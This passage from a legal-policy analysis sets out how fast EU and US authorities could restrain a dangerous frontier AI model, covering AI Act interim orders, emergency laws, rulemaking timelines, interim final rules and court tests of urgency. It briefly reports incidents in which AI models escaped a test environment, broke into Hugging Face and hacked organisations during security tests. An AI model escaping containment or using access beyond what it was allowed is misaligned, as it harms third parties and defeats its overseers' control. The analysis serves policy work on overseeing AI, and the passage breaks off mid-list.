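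A less encouraging precedent comes from competition law. In 2019 the Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop using certain contract terms while an investigation continued. The order was the first of its kind in 18 years and came 112 days after the Commission had opened the case. The TikTok feature was new, small and easy to give up, whereas Broadcom's contracts were complicated and the company fought back, as an AI developer with billions at stake probably would.

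The legal basis may also be challenged. The power to order interim measures is written into the statute in both competition law and the Digital Services Act, but for AI models it is in a regulation that the Commission adopted on its own authority, under clauses of the AI Act about evaluations and the procedure for fines. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that Parliament and the Council never granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a model's withdrawal. It could also cite the Camera Care case of 1980, in which the EU's highest court found that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the law then did not mention them.

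A company that sued over an order would still have to obey it until it persuaded a judge to suspend it. The American eviction ban of 2021 likewise stayed in force while it was being challenged in court.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The interim order and the other powers are useful only if the AI Act covers the model, and a model that does AI research inside the company that built it is a difficult case. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

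Pistillo (2025) wrote *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. The memorandum sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, along with the objections. Much depends on when the Act's research exemption ends. Apollo Research reads it as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so training a model would be exempt, but the exemption would end once the company deployed the finished model for its own staff.

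The European Commission leans the same way, with limits. Under its *General FAQ*, a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot could well meet this test. It is harder to argue that a model used only to design its successor would meet it.

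There are other obstacles. The Act's duties on model developers depend on placing a model on the market, while the term "putting into service" refers to AI systems, the finished applications built around models. The Act also exempts AI that exists solely for scientific research. A model that runs in an American data centre and serves only American researchers has a weak connection to the European market. The case for applying the Act would be stronger if the company's employees in Dublin or Paris used the model too.

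Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical question. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

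The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of this kind might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He said the EU would have to update the law if the exemption turned out to cover such models. The EU's last amendment to the AI Act took 250 days.

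Another theory would avoid part of the problem. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covered such research.

The Commission's response so far gives some idea of its speed. Officials said on July 31 that both companies had told it about the incidents before they became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), so it knew of them before it could formally compel anyone to answer. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the companies had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked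 how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but by December 6, more than four months after learning of the incidents, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A formal case might open in December or January.

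The Commission may have been able to act in less than four months, but it had little reason to order an emergency measure because the companies were cooperating and the immediate danger had passed. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Still, the Commission has never tested its urgent powers on an AI model. In this case two companies also helped it by reporting their own accidents, and there would be no accident to report if a company's model were quietly speeding up research.

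Removing a model from the European market would also do little to stop such research directly, because the developer could keep running the model in its own laboratory. The threat of lost sales might still persuade the developer to stop, but a company that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within months may decide it can do without European revenue for a while.

### Emergency laws

If the AI Act turned out not to cover the model, the EU could try to pass an emergency law. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt economic measures on a proposal from the Commission. Parliament does not vote on these measures, and a single government cannot block them.

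The Council used this route during the energy crisis of 2022. On September 14 the Commission proposed a regulation to reduce electricity use and cap the revenues of some power producers. The Council adopted it on October 6, and it entered into force on October 8, 24 days after the proposal. The producers had to comply with the revenue cap from December 1, 78 days after the proposal. Governments had already been arguing about energy prices for about a year when the Commission made its proposal, and energy ministers had asked for one five days earlier.

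An AI law might be harder to fit under Article 122, which concerns the economic situation, especially shortages of important products such as energy. If AI-driven attacks were closing hospitals and payment systems, the Council could make a good case that the economy needed urgent protection. It would have a much weaker case for stopping a research programme that had not yet harmed anyone. Parliament also objects to being bypassed, and in 2025 it sued the Council for using Article 122 to set up a €150 billion defence loan scheme.

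Some statutes give the Commission an even quicker route. Normally it must consult a committee of national representatives before it adopts detailed rules, known as implementing acts. These statutes let it skip this step on "imperative grounds of urgency" and adopt a rule that applies immediately. It must then submit the rule to the committee within 14 days, and the rule usually lasts no more than six months.

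In January 2021 the Commission used this procedure to control exports of Covid vaccines. AstraZeneca told the Commission on January 22 that its deliveries would fall far short. Eight days later, vaccine makers needed permission to ship doses out of the EU. The Commission could act quickly because a 2015 regulation on exports already included the urgent procedure, just as older statutes were the legal basis for the American export-control letter of June 2026.

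The speed led to a mistake. The Commission's first version would have allowed checks on vaccines entering Northern Ireland by overriding part of the Brexit settlement that both sides had spent years negotiating. Leaders in London, Dublin and Belfast protested, and the Commission dropped the provision within hours.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, refers only to the ordinary committee procedure. The Commission can try to stop one company with an interim order, but it cannot use the Act to issue an immediately applicable rule for all AI developers. Parliament and the Council would have to add that power before an emergency.

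## Making a rule with public comment first

An American agency that wants to bind every AI developer normally has to use notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, lets anyone comment on it, answers the comments and issues the final rule. Congress set out the core of this procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and later presidents added White House reviews. Even a rushing agency would struggle to finish in three months.

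### From legal authority to final rule

The agency first identifies the statute that authorizes the rule, and it must name that statute in the proposal. Since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision of June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI therefore runs a greater risk of losing in court than it would have a few years ago.

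Staff then draft the rule and a preamble explaining what it would do and why the agency wants it. If the rule is "significant", they must also write a cost-benefit analysis. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, lists the tests for significance, which include an economic effect of at least $100 million and "novel legal or policy issues". Almost any rule on frontier AI would raise novel issues. A January 2025 executive order also requires agencies to pick ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, though it exempts national security rules.

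A significant draft rule goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks the analysis and shows the draft to other agencies. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for its review and can extend it once, by 30 days. It can also waive the review.

The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and accepts public comments, usually for 30 to 90 days. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but the executive order on White House review recommends at least 60 days.

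Courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment, meaning roughly any relevant point that would change the rule if the agency accepted it. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to address a concern about what would happen if the rule ended up covering only some states. Commenters had raised that concern rather vaguely, so agencies now have reason to answer almost every point they receive.

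The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the people it affects could have anticipated it. If AI models become much more capable during the comment period, the agency may want a rule so different from the proposal that it has to publish a new one.

After a second White House review, again of up to 90 days, the agency publishes the final rule. The rule normally cannot take effect for another 30 days, or 60 days if it is "major" under the Congressional Review Act. That act also lets Congress cancel a rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. A rule is major if it is likely to cost the economy $100 million a year or, for example, to significantly harm competition or innovation. A ban on large training runs would surely be major, but a duty to email the government every quarter might not be.

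### How long rules usually take

Two groups with opposite views of regulation have measured the whole process. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a study of 361 major rules that 71 agencies and sub-agencies issued between 2005 and 2014. The study measured the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules, to the publication of its final version. The median was 401 days. About 46 percent of the rules took less than a year, and 11 percent took more than five years.

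According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, also counted from the first listing in the agenda but found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years. The EPA took almost four years. The average was over four years when an agency asked for public views before writing a proposal.

Much of the difference probably arises because Public Citizen's figure seems to be a mean, which a few very slow rules can raise substantially, while Cato's is a median, which they barely affect. Cato's published shares of rules by duration allow a rough estimate of its mean. If rules finished within a year took eight months on average, those in the one-to-five-year group two years, and those in the two slowest groups seven and 12 years respectively, the mean for the same 361 rules would be about two years. Cato's sample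 also includes 22 rules that agencies issued without proposing them first. Excluding them raises the median to 440 days.

These numbers are part of a dispute about "ossification", the theory that courts, Congress and the White House have placed so many demands on agencies that they can hardly make rules any more. The Cato study rejects this as a description of the whole government. It notes that the Obama administration issued 61 major rules under its banking and healthcare laws between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, which suggests that agencies can act when the president cares enough. It presents haste as the greater concern, because the analysis gets worse as the process speeds up.

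Legal Planet takes the delays more seriously but finds no hard evidence on how much of the delay comes from technical difficulty, procedure or politics. In the years Legal Planet sampled, formal White House review took only 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules. That share excludes the months agencies may spend preparing for the review.

Neither study can settle the question, because both count only finished rules, and the theory also predicts that agencies will abandon some rules and never attempt others. In the 1970s, for instance, the federal car safety agency lost court cases over its standards and came to rely more on recalls, which it could order one defect at a time. Cato's evidence is still useful for emergencies, because it indicates that the typical duration reflects ordinary priorities. An agency that set aside its other work could finish a rule in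 much less than 401 days.

### The shortest schedule for an urgent rule

How much faster an agency can make a rule depends on which delays the law imposes. The schedule below assumes the agency already has the legal authority, understands the technology and puts its best people on the rule full-time. The length of each step is an estimate, except for the last wait.

| Step | Days | What determines the length |
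|---|---|---|
| Drafting and cost-benefit analysis | 21 | Practice |
| First White House review | 10 | Executive order sets a maximum, no minimum |
| Publishing the proposal | 3 | Practice |
| Public comment | 30 | Practice, under the eye of the courts |
| Answering comments and revising | 21 | Law requires answers but sets no number of days |
| Second White House review | 10 | Executive order sets a maximum, no minimum |
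| Publishing the final rule | 3 | Practice |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 (major rule: 60) | Statute |
| **Total** | **128 (major rule: 158)** | |

Ten days is quick for a White House review but not absurd. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the White House has cleared many final rules in a few weeks, and most of them were not emergencies.

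The comment period is harder to shorten. In 1988 a federal appeals court accepted 15 days for a rule on nuclear licence fees, because Congress had given the agency a tight deadline. In 2012 another appeals court rejected a 10-day period for a rule on foreign farm workers, partly because the agency had also refused to consider some kinds of comment. Thirty days is a reasonably safe choice, and anything much shorter needs a good explanation.

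The total leaves out detection and decision, which took 17 days in the hypothetical case that began on March 1. With those included, an ordinary rule would take 145 days, taking effect on July 24, and a major rule would take 175. Both exceed the three-month budget but fit well within a year.

An agency could save 41 days if it already had a finished draft and OIRA waived both reviews. The remaining 87 days would fit into three months only if officials noticed the problem and decided to act within about four days. That seems unlikely when the development is inside a private laboratory, and a major rule would miss the three-month deadline anyway. To go faster, the agency would have to show good cause for skipping the comments or the final wait before the rule takes effect.

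### Two reporting rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows that making a rule can take much longer than the minimum. Congress passed it in March 2022 to make operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But the duty begins only after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a rule defining who must report and what they must report. Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, as Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

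CISA published its proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It then scheduled public meetings for March and April 2026 but had to call them off because its parent department ran out of funding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The meetings took place in June. CISA next expected to finish the rule by September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It missed that date too, but sent the rule to the White House on October 1.

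The White House review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By then, 1,701 days after the president signed the statute, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

The law's fixed waiting periods explain very little of the delay. CISA had proposed to cover about 316,000 organisations, many of which objected, and it then had to decide how much to concede. An agency also faces little consequence for missing a deadline, because the statute contains no automatic penalty or fallback rule. If Congress had written basic definitions into CIRCIA and let CISA refine them later, a simpler reporting duty could have started in 2022.

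The second case concerns frontier AI. On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. The department published a proposed rule 317 days later, in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the department if they planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, a level that almost no models then in use had reached. They would also have had to report very large computing clusters. The department would then have asked about matters such as safety tests and protection against theft, and companies would have had 30 days to reply.

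This was close to the easiest possible case. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. It could skip the usual analysis of effects on small businesses because no small business could afford such a training run. It also planned to use an existing White House approval for government surveys. The comment period lasted 30 days.

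In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) thought the rule would probably survive in court. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information on industries that support national defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that this was an emergency law. Bullock replied that Congress had defined national defence very broadly and that presidents of both parties had used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000-2001. The leading AI companies raised no basic objection. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration dropped it.

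The department had not yet issued a final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reported. On the schedule in the table, the rule could have been in force by December 14, 2024, more than a month before the change of president. The new administration could still have repealed a finished rule, but it would normally have had to go through notice and comment again to do so.

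The department still got some of the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent to AI companies on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden's order and more than seven months before it proposed the rule. The survey needed no new rule because the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

Even if the rule had taken effect, it might have been too slow for a fast takeoff. A company that changed its plans just after a quarterly deadline could have waited three months to notify the department, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions.

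### China's interim measures

China made its first binding regulation on generative AI in about four months. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, give the dates, all in 2023:

| Step | Date | Days since draft |
|---|---|---|
| The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a draft | April 11 | 0 |
| Comments close | May 10 | 29 |
| The administration approves the final text | May 23 | 42 |
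| Publication, jointly with six other agencies | July 10 | 90 |
| Entry into force | August 15 | 126 |

The measures took effect eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took almost two years longer.

China's formal procedure was not much quicker than the American one. Its comment period was about as long as Commerce's, and its wait after publishing the final text was a little longer than the American minimum. An urgent US rule can be scheduled to take effect only 94 days after the proposal is published. The Chinese agency saved most of its time after comments closed, when it approved a new text within 13 days. It did not have to answer every significant comment in writing, and Chinese courts cannot strike down this kind of regulation.

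The consultation still changed the text. The draft had required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody can do for internet-scale data. The final version calls for effective measures to improve the data's quality. It also drops the draft's specific fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. The exemption makes sense for a law about public content, but it would also exclude a model that does AI research inside a laboratory.

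### What agencies learn from comments

In the Chinese example, companies used the consultation to correct a technical mistake, but they also seem to have obtained lighter penalties. An agency regulating frontier AI can hardly avoid taking advice from people with a stake in the rule, because those who know most about the models work for the companies that build them. Publishing the comments helps a little, since outsiders can see who asked for what and reply.

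Comments can also reveal that a rule would defeat its own purpose. Some commenters warned that the CIRCIA proposal's definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor ones, according to Wiley's alert. In the Commerce case, Anthropic asked for changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers, as well as more time and less frequent reports. Secure handling mattered because a database of every leading company's security measures would be a tempting target for spies.

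Without prior comment, an agency finds such mistakes only after the rule takes effect. That may be tolerable for a reporting duty, which the agency can correct a month later. It is more serious for a technical order, such as cutting a model off from the internet, if hospitals or companies depend on that model in ways the agency does not know about. People outside the industry also lose their main chance to object, and judges have less evidence that the agency considered alternatives.

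Besides causing delay, consultation has the drawback of giving companies advance notice of a rule. A developer that reads a proposal to restrict large training runs has at least two months to start one before the restriction takes effect.

### Using AI to speed up rulemaking

Since 2025 US officials have tried to shorten the process with AI, mostly to repeal rules faster. In a 2025 proposal, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, promised to save "93% of Man Hours" in rulemaking, according to the blog Notice & Comment. Public Citizen, which opposes the idea, described plans for a tool that would choose rules for repeal, draft the proposals, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and write the final rules. Agencies would decide how much human approval to require.

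As far as is publicly known, the Transportation Department has gone furthest in using AI to write rules. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the department showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft a proposed rule. The presenter said AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the document Gemini produced in the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department's top lawyer later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. By January the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

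Newer models would no doubt draft better. But the department's goal was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and the urgent schedule above allows only 21. AI could speed up ordinary rulemaking, but mostly by saving time that an agency would not spend in an emergency anyway.

Agencies can also use AI to read comments. Contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand, as the law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now has a tool that classifies commenters by whether they support a proposal, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. But counting supporters and opponents is of limited legal use, because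 the agency must answer arguments, and an important argument may appear in only one comment.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) argues that agencies should use AI only where staff can check the result more easily than they could do the work themselves. An agency lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court case, but someone may have to read all 10,000 comments on a rule to be sure that an AI summary missed nothing. Ascher suggests testing the tools on old rulemakings, where the agency already knows which comments were important. Agencies could run these tests before an emergency. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, was still looking in April 2026 for a consultant to study comment processing.

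Opponents of a rule can use AI too. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comment on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Today's models could write millions of comments that each make a slightly different argument, and the agency would have to decide which ones deserved an answer.

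If AI drafted the rule and answered every comment instantly, and no official needed time to check its work, the schedule would shrink from 128 days to 86. If the White House also waived both reviews, it would shrink to 66 days, including 30 for the public to comment and 30 for companies to prepare. Under the same assumptions, a major rule would take 96 days.

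## Issuing a rule first and taking comments afterwards

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the proposal and the comment period if it finds good cause, meaning that the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency then publishes an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately, and asks for comments while the rule is in force. This would cut the urgent schedule from 128 days to about 34, because only drafting, one White House review and publication would remain.

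### What the agency has to find

To bind companies immediately, the agency needs good cause to skip prior comment and, separately, to waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. It must state its finding on skipping comment in the rule, with brief reasons. Good cause can also lift the 60-day wait for major rules.

Agencies tend to give the same reasons for skipping comment and for waiving the 30-day waiting period, but the legal tests can differ, so a careful drafter argues the two separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), some courts apply an easier test to the waiting period, weighing the need for speed against the time companies need to prepare. The consequences of losing in court can also differ. A court that rejects the reasons for skipping comment usually cancels the whole rule, but two appeals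 courts have held that a rule with an unjustified early start should take effect once the 30 days have passed.

After publication the agency collects comments, and it usually promises to answer the significant ones and issue a revised final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no deadline for this and doesn't mention interim final rules. In the 2020 Little Sisters case, on religious exemptions from contraceptive coverage, the Supreme Court accepted final rules even though the agencies had taken comments only after the interim versions were in force. The decision gives agencies a good reason to finish quickly, because doing so may save a rule whose good-cause finding was weak, unless a court suspends the interim version first.

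In the hypothetical case that began on March 1, an interim final rule would bind developers on April 21, about three months before an ordinary rule would. If the draft were already finished and the White House did not review it, the rule could bind them on March 21. That would still miss the two-week budget, because detection and decision alone took 17 days.

### Other ways around prior comment

A direct final rule is meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The agency usually publishes it alongside an ordinary proposal, and it takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency normally has to withdraw it and start again. An AI company could therefore stop a direct final rule on frontier models with one critical letter. Using the method on a contentious subject also looks bad. In August 2026 a federal appeals court accused the Biden administration of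 using a direct final rule on cooking appliances, including gas stoves, to avoid a public controversy.

Rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function" need neither prior comment nor a waiting period, and the agency doesn't have to show urgency. But some appeals courts ask for evidence that public debate would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". A rule on who may buy AI chips abroad fits this exception fairly well, but a rule on how a Californian company trains its next model fits it badly, even if the government's motive is competition with China.

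Congress can also waive the comment requirement in the statute that grants the power to make rules. It did so for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and for pandemic loans to small businesses in the CARES Act. The Defense Production Act, which Commerce used for its 2024 proposal on reporting by AI developers, normally requires 30 days of comment but allows a temporary rule without comment in "urgent and compelling circumstances". The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to state such exemptions explicitly, because courts have sometimes struggled to tell whether a statute contains one.

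### How often agencies skip comment

The fullest recent count is GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an August report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal between January 20, 2013, and January 20, 2025, about 11 percent of all major rules in that period. Of these, 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules.

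Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71 percent. GAO's previous study, in 2012, had found 77 percent for a slightly different group of rules. The 82 rules gave these reasons, often more than one at a time:

| Reason for good cause | Rules citing it |
|---|---|
| Contrary to the public interest | 75 |
| Impracticable | 53 |
| Unnecessary | 13 |

Agencies also relied on other grounds, sometimes in addition to good cause. They cited a separate statute for 53 of the 116 rules. For 17, they cited one of the Administrative Procedure Act's exceptions for whole categories of rules. Only three of those 17 used the exception for military and foreign affairs, and one of the three concerned a programme that helps service members return to civilian life. GAO could find no stated reason for five rules.

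Agencies issued 45 such major rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with between two and ten a year outside the pandemic. In total, 55 rules responded to Covid-19, and 41 of them cited good cause. Thirty of the 55 carried out the small-business loan programme, for which Congress had already waived comment. The Small Business Administration still cited good cause in 16 of those 30, presumably in case a court rejected its reliance on the waiver.

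Agencies did less analysis for the pandemic rules because they were in a hurry. Only a third of the Covid-19 rules included information on costs and benefits, compared with 93 percent of the interim final rules issued before and after the health emergency. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116 interim rules, and one rule drew more than 120,000. But they had followed only 52 of the 116 with a final rule, so interim rules are often permanent in practice.

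GAO did not assess whether any finding of good cause was justified, or whether the agencies' economic estimates were sound. The 71 percent is the share of rules for which agencies claimed good cause, and it does not show how often courts would accept those claims. Many of the rules were also unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, because four departments and agencies that run large loan and benefit programmes issued about two-thirds of the interim final rules, and a company has little reason to sue over a cheap loan. An order to stop training a model worth billions would give a company far more reason to sue.

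The count also ends on the day President Trump returned to office. In April 2025 he told agencies to use good cause to repeal regulations they consider unlawful. At least one court had held decades earlier that an agency cannot skip comment just by declaring its own rule unlawful.

### Two export rules on AI chips

GAO's list omits the two best-known interim final rules on AI, probably because the government did not class them as major. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued both under the export-control statute that waives the public comment requirement, so Commerce did not have to show good cause.

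On October 7, 2022, Commerce released the first of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Some of the restrictions took effect that day, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and the rest on October 12 and 21. The public could comment until December 12.

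Commerce relied on the export statute's exemption and, as a separate ground, on the foreign-affairs exception. It had considered using a section of the statute that includes a comment period but decided the matter was too urgent. To limit the disruption, it gave goods already on their way another month to leave and let some foreign companies continue supply-chain work in China until April 2023.

The rule had a gap, and within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip it had designed to stay just below the new limits. In October 2023 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security responded to comments on the controls with another interim final rule, which tightened the limits. A comment period before the first rule might have revealed the gap, but it would also have given Chinese buyers months to stock up.

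The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of president. It extended the chip controls to most of the world and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. But exporters did not have to comply until May 15, or until January 2026 for some provisions. The Commerce Department said the rule made new worldwide demands on a fast-changing industry, and companies needed time to understand it and comment.

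The compliance date fell 120 days after the rule's publication. An urgent ordinary rule can take effect 94 days after it is proposed, so skipping prior comment did not bind exporters any sooner. It did mean that the new administration inherited a finished rule, which is harder to drop than a proposal.

That made little difference, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

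Commerce sent a replacement to the White House in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported the formal repeal on December 2. The repeal seems to have been part of a new interim final rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. That rule became public on November 16 and took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Commerce took about 22 months to formally repeal the old rule, while the new restrictions took effect three days after it filed them.

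Export-control law is therefore the fastest tested way to make a general rule about AI. But it covers exports, and none of these rules governed how a developer trained or used a model inside its own American laboratory. An urgent rule on that would need a different statute and probably a finding of good cause.

### How courts test urgency

Courts read good cause narrowly and make the final decision on whether it exists. They look for evidence that the agency had when it issued the rule. In 1995, for instance, an appeals court upheld safety rules for helicopters in Hawaii because seven fatal accidents had occurred there in nine months. Courts have rejected findings of good cause that relied on speculation, or merely on the fact that a safety statute protects people. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts typically want the agency to identify a specific harm that the normal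 procedure would cause.

An agency also weakens its case by waiting. If it has long known about a danger, a challenger can argue that it had time to take comments and that its own delay is not an emergency. Courts have held delays of six to eight months against agencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration lost a case after waiting two years to issue emergency rules. In 2022, however, the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation.

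This objection could be serious for an AI rule, because researchers have publicly warned about an intelligence explosion for years. A judge who saw only those warnings in the record would wonder why the agency had not proposed a rule earlier. The agency would have a much more persuasive case if it could cite a new measurement, such as one showing that a model had begun to do most of a laboratory's research without help.

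Agencies sometimes argue that advance notice would cause harm. Courts accepted this argument for price controls during the 1970s oil crisis, because companies that expected a freeze would have rushed to raise prices first. In 1992 an appeals court rejected a similar argument from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which feared that developers would hurry to build before stricter permit rules began. The court reasoned that companies plan construction long in advance, and that FERC had offered no evidence they could speed it up.

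An AI rule could resemble either case. A company can copy a model's weights to another country within hours, so that is more like changing a price. Building a data centre takes years, so that is closer to FERC's case. A large training run is somewhere in between, and the agency would need to show that a developer already had the chips and the plans to start one during the comment period.

An agency cannot show good cause just by pointing to a staff shortage, a tight statutory deadline or the fact that its rule is temporary, though these reasons can help in combination. In 1984 an appeals court found good cause where Congress had required an office with three full-time employees to write several complicated rules in a short period. An AI office with a few dozen specialists might make a similar argument, but only if Congress had also given it a deadline.

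### The workplace vaccination standard

In 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to make companies with at least 100 employees require vaccination against Covid-19, or weekly tests and masks. It used an emergency power from Congress that lets it issue a temporary standard without taking comments first if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them.

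| Date | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| September 9, 2021 | President Biden announces the plan | 0 |
| October 12 | OSHA sends the draft to the White House | 33 |
| November 5 | The standard takes effect on publication | 57 |
| November 6 | A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, suspends it | 58 |
| November 12 | The Fifth Circuit extends the suspension | 64 |
| December 17 | The Sixth Circuit, now in charge of the combined cases, lifts it | 99 |
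| January 10, 2022 | OSHA can start penalising companies | 123 |
| January 13 | The Supreme Court blocks the standard | 126 |
| January 26 | OSHA withdraws it | 139 |

The standard was in force for one day before a court first suspended it. OSHA had set compliance dates in December and January but postponed enforcement after the litigation, so companies faced possible penalties for only three days before the Supreme Court suspended the standard again. Some employers had already introduced vaccination rules by then, and a court order could not undo vaccinations given under them.

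The Fifth Circuit used the delay argument, noting that OSHA had spent nearly two months responding to the supposed emergency. It added that OSHA had issued only ten emergency standards in 50 years, and that only one of the six challenged in court had survived. The Supreme Court blocked the standard for a different reason, finding by six votes to three that OSHA probably lacked the authority to issue it because Congress had let the agency regulate dangers at work, not public health in general.

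The Department of Health and Human Services also issued a vaccination rule, for staff at hospitals and other facilities, on the same day as OSHA. Both rules responded to the same pandemic, followed the same presidential announcement and skipped prior comment. On January 13, the Supreme Court let the department's rule go ahead by five votes to four, because a statute allowed the department to set health and safety conditions for facilities that take federal money. The majority also accepted the department's finding of good cause for skipping comment. Both agencies had taken about two months to issue their rules, so the different outcomes came from their statutes.

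### A test for an AI rule

Suppose an agency wants an interim final rule that requires every frontier developer to pause a model if it starts to do AI research without human supervision. Before it relies on good cause, its lawyers could work through these questions:

1. **Which statute covers this act?** The lawyers need a power over the training or internal use of models. If they have only a general power over commerce or public safety, the rule could fail as OSHA's did, however strong the evidence of danger.
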